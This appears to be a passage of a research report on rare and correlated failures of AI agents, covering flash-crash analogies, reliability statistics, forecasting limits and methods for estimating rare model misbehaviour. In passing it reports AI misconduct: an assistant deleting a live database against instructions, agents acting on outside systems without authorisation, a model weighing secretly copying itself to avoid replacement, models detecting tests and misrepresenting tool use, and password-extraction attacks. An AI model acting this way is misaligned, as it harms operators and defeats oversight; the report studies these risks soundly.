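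The study concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by buying and selling ahead of slower traders and by selling off their own holdings when buyers were scarce. Another alleged cause emerged in 2015, when US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation, including placing deceptive orders shortly before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

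The five-second pause worked because it gave buyers time to return. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011) credited the exchange for the pause but doubted that five seconds would be enough if bad news had caused the fall. An older safeguard, which halted the whole market if the Dow fell 10%, could not have helped because it did not apply after 2:30 p.m. and the selling began at 2:32.

Language-model agents could produce a similar spiral if many of them respond to the same signal in the same way. Hammond and colleagues warn that this becomes more likely if a vast number of agents run on a handful of models. But agents often take seconds or minutes per step, while trading programs take only milliseconds, so people have more time to react. Most agents also have nothing like a market price that affects them all at once.

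In other respects, agents could be harder to deal with. An exchange can halt trading in a contract from one place, but nobody can pause every agent on the internet. Share prices recovered because buyers still thought the companies were worth something, whereas stopping the agents won't restore a deleted database.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however hard people try to prevent them. These systems are complex, so their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack and few chances to improvise. Perrow's leading example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several minor faults combined in a way that the operators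 misunderstood.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the design of the system, not because they are common. Adding safety devices may not prevent them, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Such systems are also hard to manage, because tight coupling requires strict central control, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to use their judgement.

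Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, took a more hopeful view. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants that had avoided serious accidents despite dangerous conditions. They attributed this record to backup systems, constant training, close attention to small errors and a willingness to let whoever best understands an emergency take charge, regardless of rank. Their approach became known as the high-reliability school.

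Each side has a weakness. The high-reliability researchers studied organisations with good safety records, which may have been lucky or unusually well funded. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because a long period without an accident is consistent with it. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with US nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's.

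Groups of agents are clearly complex in Perrow's sense, but companies can largely choose how tightly to couple them. A company can let one agent's output trigger the next agent immediately, or hold it until someone has looked at it. The methods of the high-reliability school may be harder to apply, because they depend on staff with long experience of a system. Developers may replace the model behind an agent every few months, and researchers at Princeton University warn that an update can change how reliably an agent behaves without changing its accuracy score.

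### What can stop the growth

Using different models reduces the chance that everything fails together. In the earlier example, suppose the company runs 500 agents on each of two models, and each model has its own independent trigger with the same 1-in-10,000 daily chance. The chance that both triggers occur on the same day at least once in a year falls to about 1 in 270,000. But the chance of losing at least half the agents on some day roughly doubles, to 7%, and the expected number of failures stays at 1.1 a day. Variety is therefore most valuable when losing all the agents would be much more than twice as bad as losing half. It helps less if the two models share a weakness from their training data.

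Rate limits reduce what agents can do before anyone responds, but a limit on each agent offers weaker protection than a limit on the whole group because the total still grows with the number of agents. Limiting each of the 1,000 faulty agents to one refund a minute would cut the 20-minute loss from $60 million to $1 million, while limiting the whole group to 100 refunds a minute would cut it to $100,000.

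Hammond and colleagues suggest releasing new models gradually, so that a company could discover a faulty update while only a few agents are using it. For the most important systems, they also raise the possibility of controlling when models update and how many agents may interact. These measures would not stop an outside trigger that reaches every agent at once.

Circuit breakers stop activity when some measurement crosses a limit. After the flash crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in a stock for at least five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could set off the pause, so the Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee recommended first restricting trades to a band of prices and pausing only if that failed. An operator could similarly limit an agent to reversible actions first and shut it down only if that failed. The new market rules proved inadequate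 in another flash crash on August 24, 2015, Encyclopedia.pub reports.

Market circuit breakers can track prices, but it is less obvious what a circuit breaker for agents should track. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the risk of each step, with extra weight on the worst outcomes, and deducting it from a budget for the whole task, so a risky early step leaves less room for risk later. In tests with the model Llama3-70B, this method reduced the success rate of direct attacks on the agent from 88% with no defence to about 44%, and that of attacks through material the agent retrieved from about 46% to 14%. The method helps but is far from reliable, and the tests covered deliberate attacks rather than accidents.

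Requiring a person's approval slows a spreading failure and gives someone a chance to notice it. But it also removes much of the speed that makes agents useful, so companies under competitive pressure may drop it. Waiting for a person can also cause harm. During the flash crash, many trading programs shut down until senior staff could review and restart them, which removed buyers when they were most needed.

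### Does unreliability protect us?

Agents are often more capable than they are reliable, and this gap may delay a catastrophe. Companies will hesitate to put an erratic agent in charge of a power station, and an agent that keeps making mistakes may be unable to carry out a long, harmful plan.

Rabanser and colleagues found good evidence that AI models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested 15 models released in that period on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service, running each task five times. Many models gave different results on repeated attempts or did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and developers have since released stronger models.

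Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, a post about an earlier version of the study, argue that poor reliability will keep holding back deployment unless developers work on it directly. Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discuss a related obstacle: agents need to fail in real conditions to learn from their failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects. Both arguments are about how quickly agents will spread through the economy, and neither establishes that unreliable agents are safe. Princeton's submission, by the same research group, treats unreliability as a security threat in its own right.

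How well unreliability protects against long harmful plans depends on how many attempts agents get. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one. A single attempt succeeds about 0.5% of the time. If 700 agents try independently, roughly the number that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. Unreliability therefore offers much better protection when a failed attempt alerts someone or uses up the opportunity than when agents can try again.

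Companies' caution is an imperfect safeguard too. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In their own tests, newer models broke safety rules less often and severe violations were rare, but a single severe violation can do great damage. Erratic behaviour may slightly reduce the risk of common-cause failure, since a shared trigger might not affect every copy. But a trigger that made only half of 1,000 agents fail on the same day would still leave the company with 500 failures.

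*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will spread much as earlier technologies did and recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It describes its authors' view of the median outcome and does not try to quantify probabilities. Even if that view is right, less likely outcomes could still be dangerous.

The gap may also close. Rabanser and colleagues note that if the trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. They estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need to succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before reliability stops being a problem. At 99.999%, agents that complete a million tasks a day would still fail ten times a day, and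 by then people may have stopped checking their work.

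## Why do ordinary forecasting methods fail on these risks?

Most forecasts start from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a set of comparable past cases. For a severe failure by an AI agent, the count of past events is often zero, and the past cases may not be closely comparable. Forecasters can use theory or expert judgement instead, but a theory can be wrong, and it is hard to tell who is good at judging very small probabilities.

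### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, and every run has the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

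By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a million runs without a failure is about three in a million. At that rate, ten billion uses would produce about 30,000 failures.

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says drug regulators require the rule when a side effect never appeared in trials, but warns that it can make unseen side effects look more common than they are. Another medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects. Anthropic's January break-in would have counted as a clean run for about seven months.

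The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If a company runs 1,000 agents for 1,000 days without trouble, it has a million agent-days of evidence about faults that affect one agent at a time, and the bound for those is three per million agent-days. But a shared trigger that would disable every agent has had only 1,000 days to occur, so its bound is three per 1,000 days, or roughly once a year.

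### The limits of testing software

Aviation engineers reached this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper from NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

- **One copy:** about 1.1 million years
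- **100 copies:** about 11,400 years
- **10,000 copies:** about 114 years

Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from one experimental program and found that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that successive fixes improve reliability less and less because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving rarer ones to fix later. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can rule that out.

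For an observer with no prior opinion about a program's failure rate, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing, after a clean period t₀, is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Someone with good reason to trust the program beforehand could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from the earlier reason, not the test. The formula also ignores the possibility that a program is perfect, which is a serious omission for some narrow failures, since an agent with no means of deleting files will never delete one.

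Agents are much cheaper to copy than flight computers, and testing a million copies at once would cut Butler and Finelli's testing time to about 14 months. But Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that as cheaper computing makes longer tests possible, doubts about the test set-up become more important. They also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. What testers can establish depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. Statistical extrapolation from test results can go further than counting failures, but it requires its own assumptions.

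### Why past frequencies transfer poorly

A long record is useful only if the future resembles the period it covers. Suppose an operator runs an agent 10,000 times a day and its developer replaces the underlying model every four months. Each model completes about 1.2 million runs, so even a record with no failures only lowers the upper bound on its failure rate to 2.5 per million by the time the model is replaced. Applying that record to the next model assumes that the new one is at least as safe.

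Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two software products are, which makes this assumption hard to check. They also considered how much to trust a development method that has always worked. If the method has succeeded in all n attempts and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this formula, a developer whose first eight models were all acceptably safe would have a 90% chance of making the ninth acceptably safe.

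An agent that can only read files may have an excellent record, but that record contains no evidence about how it would use permission to delete them. Even ordinary software can be much more reliable at one site than at another.

Results from questioning a model may not carry over to an agent built on it either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, compare two versions of one situation. In a typical test, the model reads in a short paragraph that the company is about to replace it and that it could secretly copy itself, and is asked whether it will. An agent at work would instead receive a stream of emails, file listings and chat about lunch, with the important facts scattered among them or left unstated. It could also do many more things than answer "yes" or "no". Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe their evidence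 as preliminary, but it fits the mismatch between Mythos 5's answers and its actions in simulations of the UK AI Security Institute's test.

The people and agents around a system also adapt to it. Users may try inputs that testers never considered, as the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out, and some will search for inputs that cause harm. Other agents can also change the conditions. OpenAI's records from before its agents began leaving one another messages would have been a poor guide to how the agents behaved afterwards. Carpenter and colleagues call the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience the "Lucretius problem".

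Even if nothing changes, a base rate depends on which past cases an analyst treats as comparable. Suppose a developer plans 1,000 runs of a new cybersecurity exercise and wants to know how many will involve unauthorised action against outside systems. At the UK AI Security Institute's rate of 10 in 122, about 82 would. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, 6 in 141,006, there would be a 4% chance of even one. The institute's figure is probably more relevant if the new exercise allows open internet access, but it comes from runs of a single challenge.

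This is a general difficulty with comparison classes. A narrow class contains cases more like the new one but fewer of them, and no formula determines the right balance. Analysts can calculate an estimate for each of several reasonable classes and report the whole range. Here the estimates differ by a factor of nearly 2,000, so quoting either alone would mislead readers.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

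Where records are missing, analysts can reason from how a system works. They might argue that an agent cannot attack a company because it has no internet connection. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an analysis gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

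X is the disaster, A means the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "given that". Model uncertainty is the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong.

Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but the analysis has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the disaster has a 1% chance of happening.

- Contribution if the argument is sound: 0.999 × 1 in a billion ≈ 1 in a billion
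- Contribution if it is flawed: 0.001 × 0.01 = 1 in 100,000

The total is about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw, so refining the one-in-a-billion calculation would barely change the total.

A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract one to ten of every 1,000 papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious flaws is probably higher. Studies suggest that hospital staff, whose mistakes can kill, give the wrong dose about 1–2% of the time.

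"Probing the Improbable" takes as its main case the risk that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. An influential analysis for one American collider put the chance of one such disaster below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had not survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not overturn the original conclusion.

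AI developers have already had safety arguments fail. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the assumption that the agents had no internet access was false.

The formula's one-in-100,000 result depends heavily on the 1% figure, which is a guess. People who find a flaw in the argument may still have other good reasons to think the disaster very unlikely. If the disaster had only a one-in-a-million chance when the argument failed, the total would be about two in a billion. The formula therefore does not show that every imaginable disaster has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of happening.

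Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid acts like dropping a pencil. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping it would end the world, but they say there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. The correction also matters little for ordinary risks, where it might raise an estimate from 10% to 10.001%. It doesn't make all tiny probabilities suspect either, since lottery operators calculate them reliably.

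They accept that their own argument might be flawed. In their example, they revise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in a million. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that this revision is wrong should still estimate the risk at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure.

A second, independent argument can help a lot. If two such arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the first example falls to about one in 90 million. But independence is hard to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which programs written by separate teams for the same task failed together more often than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Two safety teams could similarly make the same mistake about a network setting.

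### What happened when experts made forecasts

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people made forecasts about extreme risks and tried to persuade one another. Some were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants could earn bonuses for giving persuasive reasons and for predicting what others would say.

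The table combines long-range results from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* with a later accuracy check from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both published by the Forecasting Research Institute. "Catastrophe" here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe by 2100 (median)** | 9% | 20% |
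| **Human extinction by 2100 (median)** | 1% | 6% |
| **Average probability given to four AI results that later occurred** | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| **Gold-level AI performance at the mathematical olympiad, achieved in July 2025** | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The specialists and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, and months of discussion changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) suggests that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views. Those most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, so early results could do little to settle the disagreement. The specialists were also not a representative sample. Readers of the announcement pointed out that about 42% of the specialists, compared with 9% of superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective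 altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in these risks.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This is only weak evidence that the specialists are right about the danger. The four AI results are closely related, so they amount to fewer than four separate surprises. Across the first 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship with views on long-term risk. Predicting how capable AI will become is also different from predicting whether it will cause a disaster. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust any low estimate of risk that depends on AI improving slowly.

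Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that never predicts a disaster scores well on such questions, but it would miss a disaster that did occur. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule that current trends would continue.

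### Why small probabilities are hard to score

Forecasters often receive a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores almost zero, so we cannot tell from one question which forecaster was right.

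Distinguishing a 1% risk from a negligible one takes about 300 independent forecasting questions in which the event doesn't happen. If each event had a 1% chance, the probability that none of them happened would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For a one-in-1,000 risk, it takes about 3,000 questions. Three hundred questions about AI agents in the same year would not be nearly enough, because many of the answers would depend on the same few models. Nobody could score a forecast of human extinction if the extinction happened.

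One partial solution is to add up many small probabilities and compare the total with what happened. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this with estimates of the chance that various groups would carry out biological attacks. The estimates implied 2.75 attacks between 2013 and 2022, and there was apparently one. The estimates may have been too high, but if 2.75 was the true average and attacks were independent, the chance of one or none would still be about 24%.

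Simulations offer another solution, because researchers can replay them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) had 24 AI models forecast events in a version of the city-building game SimCity, then replayed each situation 1,000 times to measure the true probabilities. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated less. Some overestimation is expected, because the researchers selected events whose true probability was at most 5%, which left little room to guess too low. The models also used little reasoning. The larger obstacle is that nobody has a trustworthy simulator of agents at work across the economy.

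The format of a question can also change the forecast. In a survey of the public for the tournament, asking for the chance of extinction as odds instead of a percentage lowered the answers by a factor of about a million, according to comments on the institute's announcement. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among specialists and superforecasters, but the tournament had not tested this. Until someone does, it is hard to know how much the format of the question affects an estimate of 1% or 6%.

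### Where forecasting still works

Forecasting works much better when events are frequent. If an agent has made 30 mistaken refunds in its last 10,000 runs, and conditions stay the same, its operator can reasonably expect about 15 to 45 in the next 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini say that engineers can often predict modest levels of software reliability accurately, and can check which prediction methods to trust by comparing their predictions with the failures that follow.

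Forecasting over a shorter period helps too. In the city simulation, the models' errors in forecasting quantities such as population were nearly twice as large at ten years as at three. A forecast about next month is also more likely to be about the same model, with the same permissions, as the data it is based on.

Forecasters can also predict precursors, the observable events that tend to come before a larger failure. When OpenAI resumed its tests in July, a forecaster could have predicted whether agents would rebuild their message board and learned the answer within two days. A forecaster could also predict how often agents will try to use credentials that nobody gave them, and have a meaningful accuracy score within a year. Turning these forecasts into a probability of disaster is harder, because it requires knowing how often a precursor leads to one. Ord and colleagues suggest a partial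 check. If a theory of large disasters also predicts smaller, more common ones, analysts can see whether the smaller ones occur at the predicted rate.

Designers can also reduce the need to forecast very small probabilities. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Anyone who needed a lower risk had to add a separate safeguard. An operator could do the same for an agent that can delete data. About 30,000 clean runs would support a failure rate below one in 10,000 for the agent, and 30,000 successful test restorations would support the same rate for its backup. If the two fail independently, which requires that the agent cannot reach the backup, the chance of permanently losing the data is below about one in 100 million per run. Supporting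 that figure by testing the whole system directly would take 300 million clean runs.

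## How far can tests reveal the probability of rare failures?

A set of tests with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate, by the rule of three. Researchers can learn more from the same number of tests by measuring how close a model came to failing, replaying real conversations, steering the tests towards failures or analysing the model's internal calculations. In favourable conditions, developers can forecast failures across about a thousand times as many inputs as they tested. But the forecasts can be far too low when real use includes kinds of input that the tests lacked. Most of the experiments used chat models or very small networks, so there is little direct evidence about agents that work for hours.

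### Measuring how close a model comes to failing

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Elicitation probability (p) is the chance that a given input produces a specified behaviour. A pass-or-fail test could record refusals for two prompts even if one produces a harmful answer once in 50 tries and the other once in a billion.

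Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the most dangerous input that a model will meet in use. Their method has five steps:

1. Measure p for each input in a test, such as 1,000 prompts from the same source as the prompts in real use.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the highest score belongs to roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt and the tenth highest to roughly a one-in-100 prompt.
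4. Fit a straight line to the ten scores, plotted against the logarithm of their rarity.
5. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in use, and convert the score there back into a probability.

Because of the double logarithm, the line never gives a probability above 1. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives the reason to expect a straight line. The highest scores in many distributions fall close to such a line, but a particular model's scores are not guaranteed to.

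Suppose the one-in-100 input has a p of one in a million, and the one-in-1,000 input has a p of one in 10,000. The values of −ln p are about 13.8 and 9.2, so a tenfold rise in exposure has multiplied −ln p by two thirds. On a straight line, every further tenfold rise does the same:

- One-in-10,000 input: −ln p ≈ 9.2 × ⅔ ≈ 6.1, so p ≈ 0.2%
- One-in-100,000 input: −ln p ≈ 6.1 × ⅔ ≈ 4.1, so p ≈ 1.7%

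No prompt the developer tested had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of causing the failure, but the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to cause it about once in 60 tries.

Small differences in the test greatly change the forecast. The forecast would be 0.6% if the one-in-1,000 input had a p of one in 20,000, and 3.9% if it had a p of one in 5,000. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it still depends on which prompts happen to be in the test.

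They tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

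Most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would write a particular sentence. This takes little compute, because researchers can multiply the probabilities the model assigns to each word in the sentence. A harmful answer can take many other forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled each prompt at least 100 times and counted any answer that contained a key word. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5. But 100 samples cannot distinguish a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance. An agent's harmful action may depend on dozens of earlier steps, so measuring its probability would usually mean running the whole task many times.

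Small chances add up over many prompts, so the total risk can be high even when p is low for every input. Jones and colleagues also forecast this total, and their forecasts from tests of 1,000 prompts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts were checked over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of inputs. Going from 1,000 test prompts to ten billion uses is a ten-millionfold increase, and nobody has shown that the straight-line trend behind the forecasts holds that far.

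### Why the forecast can be too low

The method also assumes that the test includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum show mathematically how the forecast error divides into parts. One part is noise from the random choice of test inputs. This noise follows the same pattern for every model, apart from its scale, and tends to make a ten-point forecast slightly too high. Another part comes from the curvature of the tail. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than a straight line as inputs become rarer, and too high if they rise more slowly.

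The rest of the error arises when a rare, risky kind of input is missing from the test but appears in use. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model must keep a password secret while prompts try to extract it. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts would contain none of them about 87% of the time, while a simulated deployment of 891 would usually contain at least one. A line fitted to the other prompts gives no information about these attacks, however carefully it is fitted.

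Forecasts based on real prompts have similar problems. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

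This is a much worse record than the 34% Jones and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they had an AI model write all the prompts about a given substance from a single instruction, so their prompts were probably more alike than real users' prompts. The 34% is therefore a poor guide to how often the method would underestimate risk in ordinary use.

### Training a model to fail predictably

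Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small mock test and a large mock deployment. They forecast the worst deployment scores from the test, then adjust the model to make the forecast more accurate.

This can backfire, because a model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one trial without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main version of the method therefore ignores adjustments that work by raising an input's risk score.

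With that safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterwards each reduced it by less than a factor of six. The highest chance of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with ordinary safety training. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the method reduced the error by a factor of 14, no better than training the agent to do its task well. The method did better only after the researchers also corrected both forecasts, when it reduced the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for task training.

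The gains on real toxic prompts were smaller. The first attempts ruined the model's replies. A later version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against any measure may teach a model to score well without becoming safer. The password experiment scored only the first word of each reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each of several models. The original model leaked the password in 388, and the trained model in none. The largest models they trained had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. Their tests also used only kinds of input that had appeared in training, so the method may do nothing against kinds of attack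 that nobody has collected examples of.

### Replaying real conversations

One way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an existing model, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model then writes the next response. Automated graders check these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools, and OpenAI uses the rate of misbehaviour they find as its forecast for the new model.

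The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and three model releases. For GPT-5.4, the researchers froze their predictions before anyone on the team looked at the production data. They had improved the method after the model's release, so the forecast was blind but not made entirely in advance. The forecasts for the two earlier releases were retrospective.

They first asked whether the replay could predict which kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%). A standard set of difficult prompts, which had caused trouble in earlier models, was correct in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where they had produced no failures in any model and so gave no direction. Only four of the 13 cases came from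 the blind forecast for GPT-5.4. The replay was right in all four and the difficult prompts in two, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to prove much.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay was more accurate than a forecast of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay was more accurate in 8, though developers cannot know beforehand which categories those will be. The replay can still sometimes warn them of a new problem, which a forecast of no change can never do.

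The replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate, 11.0, would have been a much better forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

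Even a perfect replay could measure only failures common enough to appear in it. A replay of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest over-sampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, but they have not yet shown that it works.

Replaying an agent's work is also risky, because an unreleased agent that can send emails or change live files could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. To avoid this, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the agent's tools, with access to the original results, a copy of the code and read-only network services. They then showed an AI judge pairs of real and simulated runs of OpenAI's coding agent. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, compared with 11.6% when the simulator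 lacked those aids. Realistic runs are necessary for predicting rare harm by agents, but this experiment does not establish that the method can predict it.

Researchers outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That is still accurate enough for outsiders to roughly check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour.

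### Models that recognise tests

A model that can detect when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. In that case, a clean result shows only how the model behaves when it detects a test, and more tests of the same kind would not fix the problem.

Williams and colleagues measured how easy tests are to recognise. In a new session, they gave GPT-5.2 records of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use.

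| | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judged to be a test when asked** | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| **Reasoning mentions being tested for alignment** | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests |
| **Reasoning about how graders or overseers will respond** | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The first row measures whether a model can spot a test, and a model that can do so will not necessarily act on it. Much of the evidence of a test was superficial, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The other two rows are more worrying because they come from the model's reasoning while it was doing the task. Alignment tests check whether a model acts as its developers intend. In these tests, graders also judged more often than in the replays that such reasoning had affected what the model did.

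Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that a model is being tested, so the results should be less distorted, though a model might still notice the test without writing that down. Agents also mistake real use for a test, as Anthropic's models did when they treated real companies as part of an exercise. Making tests indistinguishable from real use may make this mistake more likely, since an agent that often encounters realistic simulations could have more reason to doubt that a real system is real.

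### Building a small probability from larger ones

Engineers who study rare structural failures often break one small probability into a chain of larger ones. To estimate how often a river rises five metres, they might estimate how often it rises three metres, what fraction of those floods reach four metres, and what fraction of those reach five, then multiply the three numbers.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply this idea to AI models with a method called RareTrap. One behaviour they study is runaway output, meaning a response of at least 20,000 tokens, or word fragments, which wastes computing power. RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the tenth that produce the longest responses. It makes small random changes to those prompts, accepts only changes that keep the responses above the same length, and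 then selects the top tenth again. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the chain was:

- One in ten random prompts produced more than 878 tokens.
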